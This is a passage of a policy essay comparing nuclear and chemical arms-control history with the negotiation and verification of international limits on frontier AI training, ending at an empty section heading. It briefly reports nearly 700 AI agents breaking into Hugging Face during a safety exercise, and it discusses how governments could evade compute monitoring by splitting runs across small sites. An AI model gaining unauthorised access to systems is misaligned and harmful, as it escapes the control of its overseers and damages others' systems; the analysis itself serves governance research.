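According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the experts who met in Geneva in July 1958 agreed easily about tests in the air and the sea. The difficulty was telling underground tests from earthquakes. A single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons was too little evidence to show how well instruments could do this.

The number of seismic stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take some 650 stations. The Soviet delegation offered 100 to 110. The British compromise of about 170 stations aimed to identify explosions down to five kilotons, and inspectors would have had to investigate the events it could not identify. Soviet experts expected 20 such events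 a year, while American experts expected 100.

The compromise lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that, judging by new tests in Nevada, the network could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. The Air Force's seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like a five-kiloton bomb, but the true number was roughly zero. The American Albert Latter then calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might send out a signal 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would study how to evade one. Evasion proved harder in practice than in theory. By 1965 the Americans had spent over $3 million on a cavity for a small trial and had not started digging it.

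The dispute did lead to more money for research. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on seismology. An expert panel recommended roughly $18 million, and the government provided most of it. By the late 1960s scientists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. If the research had started ten years earlier, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had much less to disagree about. But better seismology alone didn't produce a full test ban.

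In the spring of 1976 Sweden proposed that scientists from different countries work out a joint monitoring system. On 22 July, as Console records, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to do so. The group had a long mandate and chose its own leaders. It kept working through the 1980s, when governments were not negotiating a full ban. Frode Ringdal, of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, was its scientific secretary throughout its twenty years.

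The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, the same number as a 1960 design. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 main stations alone to detect more than the 1960 designers expected from all 170. Nobody can say how many months the group saved the 1994–96 negotiators, but they did not have to repeat the arguments of 1959.

### What an AI limit would need checked

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, separate three tasks that an AI inspectorate might have: locating advanced chips, checking that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run, and confirming that a test of a model's abilities used the real model. They expected most of the methods to need years of research before they could be used.

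Chips are easiest to track from the factory, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones. It cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which located the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China.

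Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more than sixteen H100s, so inspectors would have to find sites hundreds of times smaller than satellites can reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart note that a government could also split a training run among, say, twenty sites of 5,000 chips each, and they think a government set on cheating would do so even if it cost 30% more. They therefore advise tracking chips. Each year without a registry leaves more chips for inspectors to find later.

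Several methods could show what a chip is doing. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Another method is a guard, which researchers call a flexHEG. It would be a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip, and it could record or block what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that adding guards to existing chips would save time but make it easier for an attacker to separate the guards from the chips.

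*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These need little preparation, but their value depends on how many staff know of a violation and how loyal those staff are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware methods by how close they are to use.

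The table's estimates for visits, add-on guards and chips that can't train come from Scher and Thiergart. Its estimate for built-in meters comes from Aarne and others, as cited by Ansari.

| Method | What it would show | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Where declared chips are | None for the technology |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden chips or runs | Little |
| Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places | Roughly where the chip is | Short, mostly engineering |
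| Guard added to existing chips | What the chip computes | Under 2 years to design and test, then installation |
| Chips that run models but can't train them | That no training takes place | At least 2 years, then mass production |
| Meter built into new chips | How many operations the chip performs | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |

The two-year estimate for guards dates from November 2024 and assumed that someone would do the work. Seventeen months later, in April 2026, Ansari still classed guards and built-in meters as needing research, so guards were not noticeably closer. Experts also disagree about cheaper options, such as limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart liked this idea because it would hamper large training runs but not ordinary use. Ansari calls such limits speculative when they are built into the chip, and warns that companies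 are already training models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

Governments would not have to wait for any of this if they accepted enough intrusion. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose starting with inspectors who have constant access to the chips. If doubts remained, a government could switch the chips off and let its rival check that they stayed off. A verified limit is therefore possible now, but on terms much more intrusive than the three visits a year that Khrushchev offered. Better technology would mainly reduce how much each government has to reveal, the issue that held up the test-ban and chemical weapons talks the longest.

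A rule about what a model can do would be harder to check. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the two looked identical from outside but had different warheads, a physical difference that experts could measure. It finds no comparable way to establish in advance what harm an AI system may do. Secure hardware could prove that inspectors tested the right model, but not that the test would reveal a dangerous ability. This is a good reason for a first agreement to limit computing power, although computing power is a poor measure of danger.

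### Why a limit goes out of date

AI developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a limit of C will, after t years, allow a model that would have needed C × gᵗ on the day of signature. Seismologists had a more stable problem, because earthquakes did not come to resemble nuclear tests more closely while they improved their instruments.

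Suppose a treaty signed in January 2027 forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft, and efficiency triples every year. By January 2030, developers could legally train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation in 2027, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the original limit on capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the same threefold rate to project a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026.

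Hidden sites would also shrink. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. Combined with the gain in training efficiency, this means a run that needs a 10-megawatt site in 2027 would need about 90 kilowatts in 2030, roughly what eighty American homes use.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates of the rate from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the upper end, a limit would be sixty times too loose after one year, and no review procedure could keep up. He concludes that governments could probably not hold AI back for more than a few months without restrictions on research, such as those in MIRI's draft.

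A limit might itself slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, so developers who can't do such runs would benefit less from known methods and discover fewer new ones. If so, rates of progress measured during an unrestricted race overstate how fast a treaty limit would lose its effect. It would be risky to rely on this, because governments could not test it until a limit was in place.

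The same numerical limit can also allow more in one country than in another. The test ban that nearly succeeded in 1960 would have exempted underground explosions below seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. They later found that this magnitude corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, because the rock was different. A computing limit would likewise be looser for the country with better training methods, and its rival might not know by how much.

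### Keeping the limit current

The simplest remedy is a scheduled review. With threefold yearly gains, a limit becomes three times too loose after one year and 81 times too loose after four, the longest interval between reviews under the Montreal Protocol. A late review can also do lasting damage. Barnett explains that governments may be unable to prove to each other that they have deleted every copy of a model, so lowering the limit doesn't ensure that models trained under the old one are gone. Each review would have to set a limit that will still be safe just before the next one.

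Existing law offers only a weak model for updating a treaty's computation threshold. The European Union's AI Act lets officials update its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so. Some experts want to raise it tenfold, because the Act is meant to single out the most advanced systems, which use more computation each year. A treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would instead have to lower its threshold over time.

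A technical body could act faster than a conference, but under MIRI's draft either Washington or Beijing could still veto any lasting change. Drafters could instead make the limit fall by a set factor every year unless both governments agreed to stop it, so a government that refused to cooperate would get a tighter limit. The schedule could still be wrong, so the body would need a way to measure progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by finding newer models that match older ones with less computation, but this approach would work less well under a treaty if developers kept their best methods secret.

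An agreement may not last even if both sides keep to its limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries keep adding computing power. As they add more, a country that cheats can advance faster, and its rival has less time to respond. In the paper's example, a country six months behind would at first need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, but two years into the pause it would need less than six. The agreement remains worthwhile for both sides until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about month 32, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth signing. These dates depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts, but it seems right that cheaper monitoring would make an agreement last longer. This suggests it would also give negotiators more time to turn an interim freeze into a treaty.

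### What can start before the talks

Most of the technical work needs no treaty. Governments could keep domestic registries of advanced chips, pay for prototype hardware and hire people to try to defeat it. Ansari argues that the hardware should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but need not be unbreakable, which should shorten the work. Officials could also prepare definitions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists questions that an international body would have to settle, such as which chips count as AI chips, whether to exempt consumer graphics cards and what counts as a data centre.

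Neither government alone can build computers that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart think doing so might take years of collaboration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing a detailed account of how to catch violators could help them. Soviet delegates made much the same complaint about Latter's cavity in 1959. Still, it is better for negotiators to learn of such a weakness before they design the inspections than after the talks have begun.

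Most of the work so far is on paper. Researchers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use, and Baker and colleagues have listed the remaining engineering problems. If chip companies began developing a built-in meter at the end of 2026, it would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on visits, cameras, informants and perhaps add-on guards.

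Most published proposals come from Western universities and think tanks, so Chinese officials have little reason to trust the designs. A joint group of government scientists, like the group of seismologists set up in 1976, could address that, and joining it would not commit either government to a limit. The seismologists had been working for more than seventeen years when negotiations on the full test ban opened in January 1994.

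## How long AI diplomacy has taken so far

No government has yet negotiated a limit on frontier AI training, so the time that would take can't be measured from past AI diplomacy. But governments have reached several modest AI agreements and one binding convention, and they have spent a long time trying to restrict a type of weapon. The dates of these efforts are a useful check on the evidence from older treaties.

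### Thirty-four months to a telephone line

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023, when they met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and they authorised further talks for 2024.

The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated the American worry about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, thinks the Chinese were genuinely uninterested, because China was focused on using AI in its industries and the extreme risks seemed remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts this. He says that Chinese engineers follow American work closely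 and that China did not fall behind by choice. If Sullivan is right, progress had to wait until Chinese officials saw the danger differently, but if Remler is right, China may have been bargaining for access to chips from the start.

That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest for more than a year. Then Claude Mythos appeared, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back from general release. In May 2026, before Trump's state visit to China, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. One told reporters that its form and formality were "yet to be determined".

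Two months later, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

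The announcement came 34 months after Woodside but only about four months after officials revived the idea. The IAEA's Statute also took 34 months from Eisenhower's speech to signature, although an agency is a much larger undertaking than an incident channel. Most of the delay was political. The 1963 hotline followed a similar sequence, in which both governments had already suggested a direct line before a crisis persuaded them to agree on one.

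The hotline memorandum, however, specified the equipment and even the cable route. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each government would tell the other. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Al Jazeera that most governments have no AI department, so it is not obvious whom to call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

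Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and probably to assign technical staff. The leaders connected by the 1963 hotline controlled their own missiles, but governments using an AI hotline might learn of an accident late, from a company with reasons to play it down.

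The two governments could find it hard to agree on a threshold for notification. Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might trigger one, a standard that would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in might not have met that standard.

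### What the two presidents will discuss

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, arguing that such rules would destroy the technology's potential. According to VOA, he calls the technology "almost completely good" but says that it has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

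Xi instead emphasized in Washington that both countries have the ability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it "always under human control". The foreign ministry added that all parties could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus as the technology develops.

These positions are closer in practice than they sound. Both presidents have resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down. Xi's words are compatible with a limit on frontier training but don't commit China to one. Trump's words seem to rule out a worldwide regulator, but they may leave room for narrow arrangements between the two governments, since his administration set up the incident channel.

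Advanced chips, the subject China raised in Geneva, remain outside the talks. Greer called them "the crown jewels of American technology" and said the September negotiations did not cover them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, which would make it harder to offer China such access in exchange for an interim freeze.

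The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an understanding about military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne reported his account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA says it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

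Bessent also described the understanding as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A commander could follow that rule by ordering an operation and then letting autonomous drones choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the idea but said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without a written agreement, officials in the two countries could remember the terms differently, and a later president would have no text to uphold.

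According to the September announcement, a further exchange on AI was also due by November. Neither AsiaOne nor VOA mentions a session of the Dialogue in its report on Shenzhen. Expectations were low in any case. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the unfinished business there. AI talks between the two countries often depend on summits where trade comes first, so an argument about tariffs can push AI off the agenda.

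### A convention with one ratification

The only binding international treaty specifically on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union. The treaty requires governments to make sure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful a system can be.

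The Council of Europe began formal work on its AI convention in 2019 through a preparatory committee, according to Agent Liability's *Council of Europe AI Framework Convention 2024 operators guide*. A successor committee drafted the text in two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council's 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. Foreign ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and governments began signing it on 5 September.

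The convention took about five years from the first committee to signature, including two years of drafting. Moser and Rose's results suggest that a negotiation among so many parties would take longer. The convention's general wording probably shortened the negotiation, since governments can agree on a principle much faster than on a rule that requires a particular company to stop doing something.

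The convention will enter into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. That is a low threshold for a treaty, but by September 2026 only the European Union had ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, twenty months after signing. It isn't a member of the Council, so at least three member states still have to ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists new signatures by Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June 2026.

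The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A government can claim to support the world's first binding AI treaty as soon as it signs, but ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic rules. Ratification would help start a conference of the parties, which could gradually build shared expectations of what the convention's vague duties mean.

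Jimoh's explanation is convincing, and it complicates the lesson of the CTBT, which has stayed out of force because it requires ratification by a demanding list of 44 states. The convention's condition for entry into force is very easy to meet, yet it has gone unmet for more than two years because no government loses much by waiting. The general wording that made the convention quick to draft also gives its signatories little reason to bring it into force.

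### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

The longest AI negotiation concerns autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a 2026 deadline for action on autonomous weapons, but reports disagree on what he wanted governments to do by then. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Jamaica Gleaner, says he wanted them to launch negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Governments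 did neither by the deadline.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed opening formal negotiations on a binding text. Around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

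The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly supports both views. Its negotiators did useful work for years under a limited mandate, but they could finish only after the Soviet Union changed its position on inspections. Agreement on the elements of a text could save time later, but it won't get Russia or the United States to join.

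Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus forum and adopt one in the UN General Assembly. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument, far more than they would need to adopt a treaty there. The CTBT's supporters took that route in 1996 to get around India's veto. They could do so because all the nuclear powers that had negotiated the text were willing to sign it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries most likely to use them, though it might make such weapons less acceptable.

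### Appeals and a panel of scientists

Two appeals have asked for stronger agreements. In September 2025 three non-profit organisations called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or abilities of AI that no country would allow, with robust enforcement, according to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article. That gave governments about fifteen months to agree on something more ambitious than the autonomous weapons talks had produced in eleven years. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* already doubted that the United States and China would slow down to adopt such limits. By late November 2026 governments had agreed on nothing close to what the call asked for.

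The second appeal came from governments. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

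The leaders want companies to test models before releasing them and to give independent evaluators access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. This is roughly the outline of an IAEA for AI, but the leaders did not give details such as the thresholds or a date for negotiations.

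If such an institution is founded, historians may trace it to this call, as they trace the IAEA to Eisenhower's speech. But Eisenhower spoke for a government that had fissile material to offer, while most of the leaders who signed in September govern countries with few frontier developers. Some of those countries do control other things that developers need. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the endorsing countries, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

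On the same day, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control. UN members had agreed in principle to create the panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025. The first short publication came two years after the initial agreement, even though the panel makes no binding rules.

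The panel's work could still shorten later talks, as the joint ozone assessment of the mid-1980s probably did. The panel has a harder task, because companies hold much of the evidence. Guterres has asked experts from frontier laboratories to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### Time against ambition

The table orders these efforts by how much they would require of states, starting with the least:

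| Effort | What states must do | Time taken | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nothing | 2 years from decision to first brief | At work |
| Leaders' call | Nothing | 2 months since launch | 22 endorsements, no talks |
| American–Chinese accord on nuclear command | Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | 1 year from first talks | Political promise |
| American–Chinese incident channel | Warn each other, in cases still to be settled | 34 months from first talks to announcement | Terms unclear |
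| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI use within broad principles | 5 years from first committee to signature | Not in force |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Accept bans or limits on a weapon | 12 years so far | No mandate to negotiate |
| Limit on frontier training | Stop companies from building some systems | Not begun | No talks |

More ambitious agreements have tended to take longer, but the pattern is uneven. The incident channel would restrict neither country, yet it took almost three times as long as the promise about nuclear command. For much of that time, one government wasn't interested. If the Trump administration had taken Sullivan's advice, the channel might have come a year or more earlier. The nuclear promise was easy partly because neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to make its launch decisions.

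How long an agreement takes to negotiate seems to depend less on its legal form than on whether it would stop a powerful state from doing something it wants to do. The Council of Europe's convention is binding, yet dozens of governments drafted it in two years because it requires little they would refuse. The autonomous weapons talks have taken six times as long, though they might end in a non-binding text, because the United States and Russia want those weapons. CNAS found the same pattern in arms control generally. By that measure, a cap on frontier training belongs beyond the last precedent in the table, since the United States and China both regard advanced AI as central to their power.

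The autonomous weapons talks may exaggerate the difficulty of negotiating a training cap, because any of the 128 states involved can block a decision, while a cap could begin with two. Russia's opposition has mattered a great deal in Geneva and would matter much less to an American–Chinese agreement on data centres. But the United States has also resisted binding rules in Geneva, so Russia's absence alone would not have produced them.

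## A calendar for a binding AI regime

Only one detailed forecast of how long an AI treaty would take has appeared. Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made it in 2023, partly from Simonelli's data on multilateral agreements. He imagined an agreement among the United States, its allies and China that would ban dangerous training runs and check compliance through inspections and chip controls. He expected it to be signed about four years (90% range of two to eight) after leaders and the public become so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible.

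### Guest's five averages

Guest averaged the time taken by five groups of past agreements and weighted each group by how relevant he thought it was:

| Group | Weight | Average, in years | What the average measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet and American–Russian strategic arms treaties | 10% | 3.4 | Formal talks to signature |
| SALT I, the INF Treaty and the NPT | 20% | 3.9 | Formal talks to signature |
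| Safeguards agreements of richer NPT members | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the NPT to the agreement's entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Those of them that concern security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

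He then lowered this to four, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. He also thought language models might help delegates find compromises. But he considered AI somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and noted that new agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. Leaders might also stall while they learned which safety measures work.

The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute two-fifths of the total. Without them, the average falls to 3.3 years. They don't really belong in Guest's estimate of the period before signature, because they measure how long states that had already joined a treaty took to put its inspections into effect. He then assumed that the period after signature would be short, with a 70% chance that governments would be following most of the agreement within six months.

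The other averages have problems too. Guest describes all of them as running from the start of negotiations, but his notes measure the time in three different ways. SALT I is in both of the first two groups, and the last group is part of the one above it, so the five averages are far from independent. The second group's average also depends heavily on the starting date. SALT I took 2.5 years, the INF Treaty six, and the NPT 2.8 from the first American draft. Those figures average 3.8, close to Guest's 3.9. Counting the NPT from the 1961 UN resolution would raise the average to 5.0.

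All five groups contain only agreements that governments concluded. Guest allows for failure separately, estimating about a 40% chance that serious talks would start even if fear of AI were widespread and campaigners pushed hard. He multiplied two guesses to get this figure, a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree informally on what they wanted and a 70% chance that talks with China would follow. He looked for data on how many proposed agreements come about and found none.

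### Newer forecasts

Most of the more recent forecasts give the chance of an agreement by a certain date, not how long the talks would last. In June 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is broader, covering any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025 it put the chance that both countries would join one at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later the 2030 and 2035 figures had fallen to 16% and 25%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, though only 22 people had taken part.

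An organisation without the two rivals looks easier to set up. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* puts the chance of one with at least three G7 members at 35%.

The most detailed recent calendar is Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. As Gan summarises it, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, wants the riskiest development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The six years between the deal and the pause would be ample time to set up inspections. But Plan A's authors chose 2029 because it suits the plan, so the date is not evidence of how fast governments can negotiate.

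### Waiting, drafting and ratifying

Splitting each precedent into three periods makes them easier to compare. Waiting runs from the first proposal until the main rivals accepted the basic kind of agreement or opened the talks that produced it. Drafting runs from then to signature. The third period runs from signature to the first inspection or, if the treaty has no inspectors, to its entry into force. Figures are in years, and a dash means the waiting period is hard to date separately.

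| Agreement | Waiting | What ended the waiting | Drafting | After signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | 0.2 | Experts met | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hotline, 1963 | 0.7 | Separate American proposal | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | – | First joint statement | 1.3 | 0.1 | – |
| American–Chinese AI incident channel, 2026 | 2.5 | Officials revived the idea | 0.3 | Terms unclear | Unfinished |
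| SALT I freeze, 1972 | over 1 | Talks opened | 2.5 | 0.4 | over 3.9 |
| BWC, 1972 | 2.6 | Soviet Union accepted a separate ban | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | about 5 | Talks on the protocol opened | 0.8 | 1.3 | about 7 |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | about 3 | Drafting committee took over | about 2 | Over 2 so far | Unfinished |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 8.1 | Khrushchev accepted a partial ban | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
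| INF Treaty, 1987 | 5.3 | Talks resumed | 2.7 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | 1.0 | Soviet Union dropped its condition | 1.9 | about 6 | about 9 |
| Iranian interim freeze, 2013 | about 10 | Secret talks | under 1 | 0.2 | about 11 |
| START, 1991 | – | – | 9, including waiting | over 3 | over 12 |
| NPT, 1968 | 8.2 | Compromise on nuclear sharing | 1.6 | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| CWC, 1993 | 19.0 | Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections | 5.4 | 4.4 | 28.8 |
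| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | about 39 | Talks opened | 2.7 | 30 so far | Unfinished |

Drafting took less than three years in every case except the Chemical Weapons Convention and START, and START's nine years of intermittent talks include a lot of waiting. Waiting times ranged from about two months to 39 years, with a median of about four years. The precedents therefore show fairly well how long willing governments take to write an agreement, but they are of little use for predicting when governments will become willing.

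The short drafting times also depend on work done earlier. Harriman could finish negotiating the Partial Test Ban in ten days because he took a complete draft to Moscow. We can tell when a waiting period ended only in hindsight. A diplomat in 1985 could not have known that the resumed missile talks would succeed when the earlier ones had failed. The table also leaves out failed proposals like the Baruch Plan, so its waiting times are probably too short.

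### An estimate for each kind of agreement

The estimates below start when both governments want the agreement in question. They add drafting time to the time after signature, using the closest precedents:

| Agreement | Closest precedents | Drafting | After signature | Total, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Promise to keep AI out of nuclear command | 0.25–1 | 0 | 0.25–1 |
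| Incident channel with agreed terms | Hotline, accident notification | 0.5–1 | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Interim freeze on the largest training runs | Iran, North Korea, SALT I | 0.75–2.5 | 0–0.5 | 0.75–3 |
| Binding American–Chinese limit with inspections | SALT I, INF Treaty, START, CWC | 2.5–5.5 | 0.5–3 | 3–8.5 |
| Worldwide convention with its own inspectorate | NPT, CWC, IAEA Statute | 3–6 | 3.5–6 | 6.5–12 |

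The ranges are judgements. For the binding American–Chinese limit, the low figures come from SALT I and the INF Treaty, in which two governments limited their own weapons. The high figure for drafting comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators had to write rules for private factories, as negotiators of an AI treaty would for private data centres. About four years looks most likely, with three for drafting and one after signature. Guest also forecasts about four years, but his forecast ends at signature.

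The upper end may be too low. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers START perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on frontier AI, and START took more than twelve years from the opening of talks to entry into force. However, a first AI limit may be easier to agree on, because it would mostly restrict training runs that nobody has started yet, whereas START required the superpowers to destroy weapons they already had.

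The range for drafting a worldwide convention starts at three years, although the IAEA Statute and the NPT were each drafted in less than two. Both left the details of inspection to be settled after signature, which took up the time saved in drafting.

None of these totals includes waiting. The Super Intelligence Dialogue doesn't end the wait for a limit, because neither government has said it wants one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends talks in which each side explains how it assesses and reduces particular risks, and stresses that these would not be negotiations. Such talks could still shorten the wait, as the seismologists' work may have done for the test ban. Arranging them also takes time. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recounts that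 officials held their first AI dialogue six months after the Woodside summit.

### What moves the dates most

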